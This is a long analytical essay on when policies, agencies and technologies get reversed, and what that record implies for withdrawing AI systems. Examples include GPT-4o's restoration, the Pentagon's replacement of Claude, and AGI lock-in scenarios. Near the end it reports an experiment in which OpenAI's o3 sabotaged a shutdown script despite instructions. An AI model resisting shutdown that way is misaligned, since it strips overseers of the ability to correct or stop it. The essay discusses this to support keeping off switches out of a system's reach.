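Trials that pay individuals to leave have the same limitation. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott and colleagues, found that American adults who left Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier, by about 0.09 standard deviations, but their friends stayed on it. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, came closer to measuring an effect on a whole group. It compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times between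 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. This is good evidence that a social network can harm a group, but the users were young adults on an early website without today's video feeds, and the effect was small compared with the harm that Haidt describes.

The disagreement is partly about whether a product must be shown to be safe or to be harmful, the question that divided Henderson and Kehoe over leaded gasoline in 1925. In 2023 the US Surgeon General said there was not yet enough evidence to conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. Later that year, a committee of the US National Academies found that research did not support the conclusion that social media changed adolescents' health across the population. Both statements can be true, and whether they justify a ban depends on which standard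 of proof applies. Social media is a harder case than lead because refiners had other ways to stop engine knock, whereas some isolated teenagers may have no good substitute for friends they know online.

The dispute over harm makes reversal harder even where the law has changed. Parents who doubt the harm may help a child keep an account, and courts have to weigh a restriction on speech against benefits that researchers dispute.

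### After Australia's first year

Australia shows that a legislature can quickly withdraw the legal permission for children to hold social media accounts. But children have only partly stopped using the platforms, and there is little sign so far that they are returning to what they did before social media. In eSafety's survey, most reported little or no change in their offline activities or wellbeing, which is unsurprising after three months in which most of them kept using the platforms.

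The effects on a generation will take much longer to measure. eSafety plans to run surveys until late 2027, and a government review of the law is due to begin by then. A child who was ten when the law took effect will not turn 16 until around 2031. Because the law applied to all Australian children at once, researchers will have to compare them with children in countries that set a limit later or never did.

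## How often reversals happen and what predicts them

A few researchers have estimated how often reversals happen by taking long lists of policies, programmes or government agencies and checking which ones survived. This avoids the selection bias that comes from studying famous cases. Research on technologies still consists mostly of studies of individual cases.

### Policies that voters narrowly passed or rejected

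The economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced the history of more than 800 US state policies that had been the subject of close referendums since 1900, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). Each vote was within 2.5 percentage points of the share needed to pass. He studied close votes because popular laws are more likely both to pass and to last, so comparing all the laws that passed with all those that failed would not show how much the original decision mattered.

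This method is called a regression discontinuity design. A proposal that got 50.3% of the vote and one that got 49.7% probably had about equally strong support, and bad weather on election day might have changed either result, but only the first became law. If the narrow winners and narrow losers were otherwise alike, a later difference in how many are in force must come from whether they passed. The researcher estimates how the outcome varies with the vote share on each side of the cutoff, then measures the jump at the cutoff.

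A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Rejected policies were therefore more likely to have become law than approved ones were to have disappeared (nearly 40% versus a little over 20%). The hundred-year figures are less certain than the size of the dataset suggests, because only the oldest referendums took place that long ago.

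Most of the rejected policies that later became law did so within a few years or decades. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) shows how this happens, using 1,640 local referendums on paying to preserve open land, held in 1,031 American towns and cities between 1988 and 2012. Supporters who narrowly lost still wanted the land preserved and could seek another vote. Places that narrowly voted no went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums each than places that narrowly voted yes, and to pass about 0.28 more. Second attempts succeeded about half the time.

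Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence to fading attention. A referendum takes place when interest in an issue is unusually high. Afterwards people turn to other things, and the result stands, whether the policy passed or failed, because few people are working to change it. He found no sign that voters changed their minds once a policy was in place, or that policies built up their own support.

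He also looked for characteristics that predicted how long the result of a vote would last. The size of a policy's impact did not predict this, whether he rated it himself on a five-point scale or used official forecasts of its effect on the budget. When a policy directly affected more people or had received more news coverage before the election campaign, people were more likely to repeal it if it had passed, or to pass it later if it had failed. Both findings fit his explanation, since a policy can matter a great deal without many people thinking about it.

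The study has two main limits. Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in force if some version of it was, and he could not fully account for different laws that had much the same effect. He also studied close votes, which are unusual. In his simulations, passing a proposal made about a quarter less difference after a century if more than 55% of voters supported it, because such a proposal would often have become law anyway.

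### How often programmes and agencies end

A referendum result can stay in force for decades without renewal, but most spending programmes need money from each new budget. In *After Enactment* (2010), the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed 2,059 US federal programmes between 1971 and 2003, of which 197 ended. During its first decade, a programme had roughly a 1% chance of ending each year.

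That yearly chance is the programme's hazard rate. At a constant rate of 1%, 90% of programmes would survive ten years and 82% twenty. The calculation is the same for a law that needs repeated renewal.

Programmes changed much more often than they ended. The yearly chance that a programme would either end or change was about 4.5%. At that rate, about 40% would still be running unchanged after 20 years, because each year's risk applies only to the programmes that have not yet changed or ended. Berry and colleagues infer from this rate that every programme can be expected to change or die within 20 years, but adding 4.5% twenty times gives a cumulative hazard of 90%, not a probability.

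*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, shows that 27 of the 175 government agencies that existed in 1923 had ended by 1973, a death rate of 15% over 50 years. This research once suggested that agencies almost never end, because Kaufman listed 421 agencies in total and the 27 deaths were only 6% of them. But the 246 agencies added to the original 175 were founded after 1923 and were on the list because they still existed in 1973.

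Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out a more serious problem, which is that Kaufman's sample favoured agencies that lasted. An agency founded in 1935 and abolished in 1943, for example, would not appear in it. Lewis instead took 426 federal agencies created from 1946 onwards and followed them to the end of 1997. By then 251 had ended, which is 59% (Lewis gives 62%). The agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, so the average rate of termination was 3.8% a year.

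The table shows how many agencies or programmes would be left if each rate stayed constant.

| Group | Yearly rate | Left after 20 years | Left after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies existing in 1923: ended | 0.33% | 94% | 85% |
| Federal programmes: ended | 1% | 82% | 61% |
| Agencies created from 1946: ended | 3.8% | 46% | 14% |
| Federal programmes: ended or changed | 4.5% | 40% | 10% |

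The rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Lewis did not count an agency as ended if it had only changed its name or moved whole into a larger body. But he did count it as ended if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff and some of its work continued. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, and gave its remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation. An agency can therefore end while some of its work continues, which helps explain why agencies appear to end almost four times as often as programmes.

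The studies are consistent with a government that often changes and reorganises what it does but seldom stops doing it. State policies passed by referendum seem to last even longer than federal programmes. If the losses among policies that passed narrowly had been spread evenly over the century, they would have been about a quarter of one percent a year.

### Changes of party, and reviews that made little difference

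Berry and colleagues found that a programme was more likely to end if the party that enacted it later lost seats in Congress. Lewis found a similar pattern for agencies. An agency's yearly risk of ending was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, since the agency then had fewer defenders with the power to save it. When control passed completely from one party to the other, the risk more than tripled.

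Reversal was also less likely when more people had to agree to it. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, which a president can usually abolish without Congress. In any given year, agencies designed to be temporary were almost four times as likely to end as others. Whether an agency had its own line in the federal budget, Lewis's rough measure of size, made no clear difference, and neither did the size of a policy's impact in Freitas-Groff's study.

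Evidence of poor performance seems to have mattered less than politics. Under President George W. Bush, the White House budget office graded federal programmes on their design, management and results. *What drives program terminations for the federal government?* (Kasdin and McCann, 2022) found that these grades did not seem to affect which programmes ended, whereas changes in party control of Congress did. This is a problem for anyone who defends a decision by promising to review it later, because even if the review shows that a programme has failed, somebody with the power to end it must also want to.

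An agency's risk of being terminated also depends on its age. Using Lewis's data, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that the risk rose to a peak at about five years and then fell. Political scientists had long assumed that it was highest just after an agency's creation and fell as the agency gained allies. Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians need time to learn whether an agency works, because it makes the news mainly when something goes wrong, which is rare. Ending an agency is also expensive and hard to undo, so politicians have a reason to wait for better evidence.

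Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to end when the budget deficit was high, although politicians usually say they are abolishing agencies to save money. Closing an agency costs money at first, because the government has to pay off staff and move continuing duties elsewhere. Deficits also made temporary taxes less likely to end, though for different reasons.

### Research on phasing out technologies

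No comparable estimate exists of how often countries abandon a technology in use. Trencher and Newell note in *Deliberate decline as a decarbonization strategy under the Paris Agreement* that research on deliberate phase-outs has concentrated on single cases or single industries, such as coal and cars. Researchers also tend to choose technologies that a government has already decided to end, which leaves out those that nobody tried to stop.

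Rosenbloom and Rinscheid (2020), in *Deliberate decline*, argue that innovation alone will not be enough to phase out fossil fuels, because existing systems are too deeply locked in, and that governments also need to bring about the decline of the old technology. Many economists and officials had hoped that cleaner technology would displace fossil fuels by competing with them. Rinscheid and Rosenbloom, in *Decline in carbon-intensive arrangements can help mitigate climate change*, add that the decline of an old technology can make room for its replacements, as happened with CFCs.

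An industry can resist decline for a long time. British coal output peaked in 1913, but the last deep mine did not close until 2015. Turnheim and Geels's *The destabilisation of existing regimes* follows the industry to 1967 and describes three processes that affected one another: outside pressure built up, companies responded to it, and people in the industry gradually lost their commitment to the old way of working. A companion article, *Regime destabilisation as the flipside of energy transitions* (Turnheim and Geels, 2012), continues the history to 1997 and treats the decline as political and cultural as well as technical and economic. An industry under pressure can lobby, cut costs or improve its product, so early pressure may produce little visible change.

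Britain ended coal-fired electricity much faster. Coal supplied about 40% of its electricity in 2012, and the last coal power station closed in September 2024. *From terminating to transforming* (Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2021) attributes the decline to a combination of government commitment, emission rules, a carbon price and available alternatives. But ending one product does not necessarily end the wider practice it belonged to. The paper points out that Britain continued to rely heavily on natural gas. Similarly, pesticide production and use grew after countries banned the pesticide DDT.

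Phase-outs can themselves be reversed. Swedes voted in a 1980 referendum to phase out nuclear power, and parliament set 2010 as the final date. Sweden closed two reactors, but in 2010 parliament voted to allow new ones to replace those still running. Rinscheid and colleagues cite this as a warning about what can happen when a government plans to phase out a technology without developing its replacement.

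*Why Bans of Internal Combustion Engines Don’t Make Sense*, by the Breakthrough Institute, an advocacy group, argues that bans succeed when an affordable substitute is already available, and cites CFCs as an example. The example fits poorly, because substitutes for most uses of CFCs were still years away when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It may be enough that a substitute is feasible, even if it is not yet available.

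The main risk in a phase-out also changes over time. According to *Phases of fossil fuel decline*, which compares coal in South Africa, the United States and the Netherlands, the risk at first is that nothing changes. Once decline begins, it is a backlash from companies and workers, and later it is despair in the regions that depended on the industry. Some governments try to limit the backlash by avoiding an outright ban. *Quasi-Bans* (Yanguas Parra and Markard, 2026) reports that Swiss heating rules did this effectively when combined with subsidies for alternatives. The rules targeted the large group of owners who neither strongly supported nor strongly opposed the change.

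The research group AI Impacts has studied a different kind of case, in which people held back from a technology despite strong reasons to use it. Its examples include geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. In 2021, opposition from the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, helped stop a Harvard test flight in Sweden for research on reflecting sunlight. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024. Stopping it was easy because nobody yet depended on the technology. Such cases show that people can refuse a tempting technology, but they provide little evidence about whether people could give one up after twenty years of use.

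### Comparing the cases

The table below compares 16 attempted or possible reversals. The first 11 concern ending something and the last five concern restoring something.

A substitute is another way of meeting the same need. "Who must agree" lists those who must consent to the reversal. "Harm visible" refers to the harm of leaving things as they are. "Old ability kept" means people could still do what they did before. The default is what happens if nobody acts. A dash means the question does not apply. The entries are judgements, and several are debatable.

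| Case | Result | Substitute | Who must agree | Harm visible | Who loses | Old ability kept | Default | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Prohibition | Repealed 1933 | State controls | Congress, 36 states | Yes | Temperance groups, bootleggers | Partly | Continues | Decades |
| 1979 Iran emergency | In force | Partial | President | Little | President | Yes | Ends | Little |
| British income tax, 1816 | Ended | Other taxes, debt | Parliament | Yes | Poorer consumers | Yes | Ends | Little |
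| British income tax since 1842 | In force | Costly | Parliament | Yes | Those helped by lower duties | Partly | Ends | Little |
| US assault weapons ban | Lapsed 2004 | None | House, Senate or president | Disputed | Supporters of the ban | Yes | Ends | Little |
| US leaded gasoline | Ended 1996 | Yes | Regulator, Congress | Once measured | Lead makers, small refiners | Yes | Continues | Decades |
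| CFCs | Nearly all production ended by 2010 | Within years | Most governments | From 1985 | Producers, at first | Partly | Continues | A century or more |
| IPv4 | In use | Yes, but incompatible | Every network | Little | Those who leave early | – | Continues | None |
| Driving on the left in Sweden | Ended 1967 | Yes | Parliament | Partly | Everyone, briefly | – | Continues | None |
| German nuclear power | Ended 2023 | Yes | Parliament | Disputed | Owners | Yes | Continues | Millennia |
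| Children's social media in Australia | Slightly reduced | Partial | Parliament, platforms, children | Disputed | Children who leave early | Partly | Continues | Unknown |
| Navigation by the stars | Teaching restored | GPS | Navy | Later | Almost nobody | Yes | Stays lost | – |
| Fogbank | Restored 2008 | Not used | One agency | Yes | Taxpayers | No | Stays lost | – |
| US rare earths | Partly restored | Imports | Owner, government | From 2025 | Taxpayers | Partly | Imports continue | – |
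| Japanese reactors | 15 of 54 restarted | Costly imports | Owners, regulator | Yes | Opponents | Mostly | Stay shut | – |
| German reactors | Not restarted | Yes | Parliament, an owner | Disputed | Present owners | Less each year | Dismantling continues | – |

A substitute was available or within reach in six of the seven cases where something ended. The exception was the assault weapons ban, whose opponents did not want anything in its place. A substitute is not enough by itself, since IPv4 has one and is still in use. Substitutes hinder restoration because they reduce the pressure to bring the old method back. For example, the United States could buy rare earths from China, and Germany has other power stations.

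The number of people who must agree to a change helps explain why Sweden could switch sides of the road in ten minutes while the internet has needed decades to adopt IPv6. It also matters whether those people would lose by the change. A president can end the Iran emergency alone, but he would give up his own powers by doing so, and none has done it. In 1816, by contrast, members of Parliament were under pressure from taxpayers.

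Those who lose from a reversal cannot always prevent it. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, and the German government compensated the owners of the country's nuclear reactors. The makers of lead additives had no replacement to sell, but by the 1970s they faced carmakers that needed unleaded fuel. After 1842, by contrast, anyone who wanted to abolish the British income tax had to overcome opposition from merchants and manufacturers who had gained from lower import duties.

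Visible harm seems to affect when a reversal happens more than whether it does. The ozone hole, the Fukushima accident and the Depression each drew attention to a decision people had already disputed for years. This fits Freitas-Groff's finding that vote results are less likely to last when more people are paying attention. Lead in gasoline caused no comparable event, and scientists had to measure it in blood and teeth before most people could see the harm.

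Of the four arrangements set to end by default, two ended and two are still in force, so an expiry date alone does not predict which ones end. Congress had to act to renew the assault weapons ban, while a president can renew the Iran emergency alone. In Lewis's much larger sample, temporary agencies did end sooner, but many were created to do a single job and were no longer needed once it was finished.

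The restorations differed most clearly in whether the old ability had survived. The Navy and the Japanese reactor owners could still find most of the people and equipment they needed, while the makers of Fogbank could not. This finding is partly true by definition, since there is less to restore when more has survived. It is still useful because people can pay to preserve an ability before they know whether they will need it.

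How long the residue lasts does not seem to affect whether use stops. CFCs and nuclear waste have some of the longest-lasting effects in the table, but governments ended the production of CFCs and Germany closed its reactors. A long-lasting residue limits how much can be cleaned up afterwards, and it makes the timing of the decision to stop more important because every extra year of use adds more residue.

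### What so few cases can prove

Sixteen cases are too few to show how much each factor matters. Even if each of the seven factors could take only two values, there would be 128 possible combinations, and the cases could cover at most 16. Several factors also tend to occur together. Sweden, for example, had a single authority, a simple substitute and no powerful losers, so its success cannot show which of these was decisive.

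With so many factors, some will also seem to matter by chance. Suppose five of ten cases ended in reversal, and somebody scored a factor by tossing a coin for each case. If either the factor's presence or its absence could count as predicting reversal, it would have an 11% chance of sorting at least eight of the ten cases correctly. With seven such factors, there is a 56% chance that at least one would do so. The real scores may also be biased, because anyone who fills in the table already knows how each case ended.

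*Have we been here before?*, a review of energy phase-outs in twenty countries, warns that arguments from past cases tend to be "partial and anecdotal" and can mislead. It groups the influences on phase-outs under cost and performance, infrastructure, public acceptance, established interests and the mix of policies. These overlap with the factors in the table, which is some reassurance that no obvious factor is missing, though researchers who study similar famous cases can easily overlook the same factors.

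The evidence is strongest for three predictors of reversal: changes of party, public attention and the number of people who must agree. Studies of hundreds of policies, programmes or agencies support them, but almost all of those studies are American and none is about technology. The evidence that substitutes and surviving skills matter comes from individual cases, though it is easier to trace why they matter. A better test for technologies would follow every product that regulators considered restricting in a given decade, including the ones they left alone, for the next fifty years.

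## What the record implies for decisions about AI

An organisation that is unsure about an AI system can deploy it, or delegate work to it, and plan to reconsider when it knows more. The plan depends on five premises:

1. Somebody still has the authority and the means to reverse the decision.
2. People notice problems in time.
3. Those with the authority want to act.
4. People can still do the work without the system.
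5. People can undo the effects that built up in the meantime.

To stop using an AI system, people must notice the problem, have the authority to act and be willing to do so. Restoring the earlier way of working also requires that the old skills survive, and repairing the damage requires that the effects be reversible. If each of these five conditions had a 90% chance of being met, independently of the others, all five would be met only 59% of the time. But the conditions are linked. For example, people who have forgotten how to do a job are worse at noticing when a machine does it badly.

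### Who can still switch it off

The authority to reverse a decision can survive for years while almost nobody expects to use it, as it did under Prohibition. It can also disappear unexpectedly. In 1976 Congress gave itself the power to end a national emergency by simple majority, but it lost that power in 1983 through a court case about deportation.

Whether an AI model can be withdrawn depends largely on who has its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw the model from everyone at once, but it cannot recall weights that have become public. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights online. A government could still ban such a model, but its use would end only if everyone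 with a copy stopped running it. Scientists could detect illegal CFC-11 in air samples, but a copied file leaves no such trace.

Public weights do have one advantage for people who depend on a model, which is that its developer cannot take it away from them.

### Noticing problems in time

Companies have noticed some failures of automation quickly because customers complained or staff could see the problem. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice system for customer calls. It reversed the decision in August, after the workers' union said calls were increasing.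 These two cases don't show how often companies rehire, because companies that automate work successfully, or quietly undo the change, attract less attention.

Slow, widespread harm is hard to notice. Leaded gasoline had been on sale for 42 years before Patterson showed how far typical lead levels were above natural ones, partly because everyone Kehoe could test had been exposed. AI could create a similar problem in schools. If nearly all pupils write with AI, researchers will have few others to compare them with. Introducing a system in some places before others preserves a comparison group but delays any benefits for the places that wait.

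### Whether those in charge want to act

Members of Parliament ended the income tax in 1816 under pressure from taxpayers. By contrast, the Bush administration's grades for federal programmes seemed to have no effect on which ones ended, so noticing a problem is not enough.

An Australian benefits scheme called Robodebt shows how long an automated system can continue after its faults become public. It used a simple calculation, not AI, to look for people who had been overpaid. The calculation spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, so someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while unemployed, and could receive a demand for repayment. The government expanded the scheme in 2016 and removed most of the human checks. Journalists and the national ombudsman had reported problems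 by April 2017, but the government, which had been counting on the scheme to save money, kept using the method until November 2019, shortly before it conceded a court case.

Users can also press a company to keep a system it wants to withdraw. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o, which tended to flatter them, and they protested. OpenAI gave in within 24 hours and restored the model for paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

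OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, and this time did not restore it. Fortune (2026) reports that a podcast interviewing the chief executive, Sam Altman, a week earlier had received thousands of messages about the model. But only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure may understate demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. Even so, the six-month delay had given people time to move to newer models. Some business customers kept limited access until April 3, according to OpenAI, and developers could keep using GPT-4o in their own products.

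The two largest American school districts have changed course on AI twice. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York City followed in January 2023. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was encouraging schools to use it, saying the district had been "caught off guard" (Education Week, 2023). In September 2026 both districts restricted AI again, after campaigns by parents and teachers. New York blocked it for roughly 600,000 pupils up to eighth grade (Axios, *AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 2026) and limited older students to approved tools. Los Angeles suspended students' use of generative AI on district devices for a year (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026).

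These districts changed their rules easily, but ending the use of AI is harder. Klein (2026) explains in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that search engines, presentation software and translation tools now include generative AI. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries in Google's search results, but students still see them. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that it might be impossible to simply switch off generative AI for a whole school. Kelly Clancy, a parent who campaigns for caution in New York, called this "a lazy argument" for not trying. Schools can still block the chatbots that write essays, which is probably most of what the districts want.

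People can also reverse the safeguards meant to make a deployment safe. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to pausing the development of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors continued, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little. Anyone who accepts a risky deployment because the developer promised to stop if danger appears is relying on a promise the developer can withdraw.

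### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The US Navy brought back navigation by the stars far more easily than the US government brought back Fogbank. The best-documented withdrawal of an AI system so far was an easier test of reversibility than either, because the organisation replaced the system with other AI systems.

President Trump ordered the US government to stop using Anthropic's products on February 27, 2026 (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic had insisted on contract terms that barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and in March it formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Fortune (2026).

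By then Claude was part of Maven, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and helping the military choose targets. Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Jerusalem Post. The military therefore kept using Claude in its campaign in Iran after the ban, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Capital Brief.

In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5, the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026)). The replacement took just over seven months and finished more than a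 month after the deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean report based on the BBC's, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

Seven months is quick compared with the decades some agencies have needed to replace COBOL programs. Claude had been in use for much less time than those programs, and OpenAI, Google and xAI could supply substitutes. Michael said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT, though he was defending his own department's decision. He also said relying on one model had been a mistake.

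The Pentagon withdrew one company's product but kept delegating work to AI, so its experience does not show how well analysts could do that work without AI, or how long they would need to relearn it. Commonwealth Bank's reversal was easier in this respect because it came within weeks, before the bank had lost most of the people who knew the work.

Skills can fade even while people practise them part of the time, as may have happened to the Polish doctors who used AI in colonoscopies. They can also decline before a machine takes over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". If students expect AI to do a job soon, fewer train for it, and employers have less reason to teach the skills. Employers then have fewer skilled people, which gives them another reason to automate.

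### What people can undo afterwards

Money is relatively easy to return. In 2020 the Australian government agreed to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people affected by Robodebt. It could do so because it had records of whom it had charged and how it had calculated the debts. But a later public inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

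As in the historical cases, only some decisions involving AI can be corrected later. A bank can reconsider loans that a faulty model refused if it kept the applications and the model's decisions, although some applicants will have lost the house they wanted to buy. If a model helps a military choose the wrong target, replacing the model later does not help the people who were hit. A promise to revisit decisions is therefore more useful when organisations can correct them one at a time than when they kill people or release something that cannot be recalled.

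### Could AI make some decisions permanent?

Some researchers think that advanced AI could make reversal much harder than it has ever been. In an essay for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that past rulers could not control the future for long because they died, could not choose their successors' values and could not create institutions that would reliably follow their wishes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the mental work people do, might remove these limits. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and give it control of the police and army. The government could keep copies of the AGI in several places and use the original to check that later versions had the same goals.

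MacAskill takes this argument from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They use "lock-in" differently from the economists who study switching costs. They call a feature of society locked in once its long-run outcome is much less uncertain. A country might become locked in to dictatorship in this sense even if its laws kept changing.

This argument requires an AGI that reliably keeps the goals its makers gave it, and a government strong enough to stop outsiders from interfering. No ruler has had such an AGI, so the historical record cannot test the argument. MacAskill is not confident that both conditions will be met. But if they were, they would prevent a change in who holds power, which is one of the best predictors of reversal.

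Kulveit and colleagues describe a more gradual loss of control that requires no dictator. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI did most of the work, they would need people less, and votes and boycotts might have less effect. An organisation that kept people in charge would be slower than its competitors and could lose to them. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be "effectively irreversible", even if each step looked small.

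Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the processes that would speed up the loss of control but leave out those that would slow it. He argues that people who expect to lose from AI will organise against it, and that the trend may reverse. The school restrictions are a small example, and the histories of Prohibition and the British income tax give his argument some support.

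Kulveit and colleagues would answer that governments in those cases still depended on the people who opposed them. The merchants who petitioned Parliament in 1816 paid the tax. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, petitioners might have less influence. This is a strong reason not to assume that opposition will always work as it did before, but it applies to an economy much more automated than today's.

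In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They urge governments and others to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. If they are right about the pace, people will have more time to notice mistakes. But slow adaptation could also make AI harder to remove later. Organisations spent decades fitting COBOL programs to their work, which is largely why those programs are now so slow to replace.

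### Differences from the historical cases

AI is easier to reverse than most earlier technologies in one respect, because a company that has kept the previous version of a model can return to it in minutes. Storing a model costs almost nothing compared with maintaining a closed nuclear plant. But the Pentagon found that the work built around a model takes longer to change.

AI may also help people recover lost skills. It can already explain old code, and it could answer a trainee's questions at any hour. But it has no direct access to knowledge that nobody wrote down. A model trained on all the surviving documents about Fogbank might not have identified the crucial impurity, though it might have suggested experiments that would have revealed it.

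Rapid adoption makes reversal harder. Leaded gasoline took about a decade to spread to nearly all American gasoline, whereas Los Angeles schools were dealing with ChatGPT within weeks of its release. If the number of tasks an organisation delegates to AI doubled every six months, a review after two years would cover a system handling 16 times as many tasks as the one managers approved.

Competition can make it easier or harder to reverse the use of AI. It gave the Pentagon other models to switch to, but it also gives each developer a reason to continue even if it would prefer that everyone stopped. No authority can order every AI developer in the world to pause, as Sweden's government could order all drivers to change sides of the road at once. Governments can sometimes overcome this problem by restricting trade with countries that stay out of an agreement, as they did under the Montreal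 Protocol. That was easier with a few large chemical producers than it would be with software that anyone can copy.

The most unusual difference is that an AI system may influence the decision about its own future. It can do so without intending to, as when people who had grown attached to GPT-4o campaigned to keep it. An agency might also ask an AI system to summarise complaints about itself, a little like leaving research on leaded gasoline to the companies that sold it.

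In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The setting was artificial, and the model had access to the script. The result is a reason to keep the off switch where the system cannot change it, and to have people check the evidence used in a review.

### Precautions that the cases support

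An expiry date is most useful when the system stops unless someone other than its operator votes to keep it. In a companion essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests such dates for major new laws and institutions, including any international project to build AGI. He cites Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. Countries founded it under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Even when an expiry date helps win support, it should not replace scrutiny at the start.

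MacAskill also suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. An employer could more simply require a new vote whenever the system's workload doubles. What happens if nobody acts also matters, because the use of AI ends when a temporary permission expires but can resume when a temporary ban, such as the one in Los Angeles schools, expires.

Keeping people in practice need not be expensive. Suppose an agency uses AI to decide 200,000 benefit claims a year, and a person needs half an hour to decide one. If staff decided 5% of the claims without seeing the AI's answer, they would need 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs. Three people could not take over all the claims, which would require about 60, but they could train others. Comparing their 10,000 decisions with the AI's would also help the agency find errors. Staff would also need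 simulated cases to prepare for rare emergencies, because ordinary work would give them too little practice.

A fallback needs testing before anyone depends on it. TSB's customers lost access to their accounts because the bank had not tested its new system well enough, and an organisation can make the same mistake with an old method it has not used for years. To test its fallback, the organisation could switch the AI off for a day, at a quiet time, and see which tasks stop. A second AI model protects against losing a supplier, but it may not protect against a fault that both models share, and it does not help if the organisation decides that people should do the work.

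Finally, somebody needs to check that use has stopped after a withdrawal. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features in the government's tools, but a gap that large gives staff a reason to evade a ban. Employers also need to check for AI built into other software or used by their contractors. Official figures may miss such use, as they did with illegal CFC-11.
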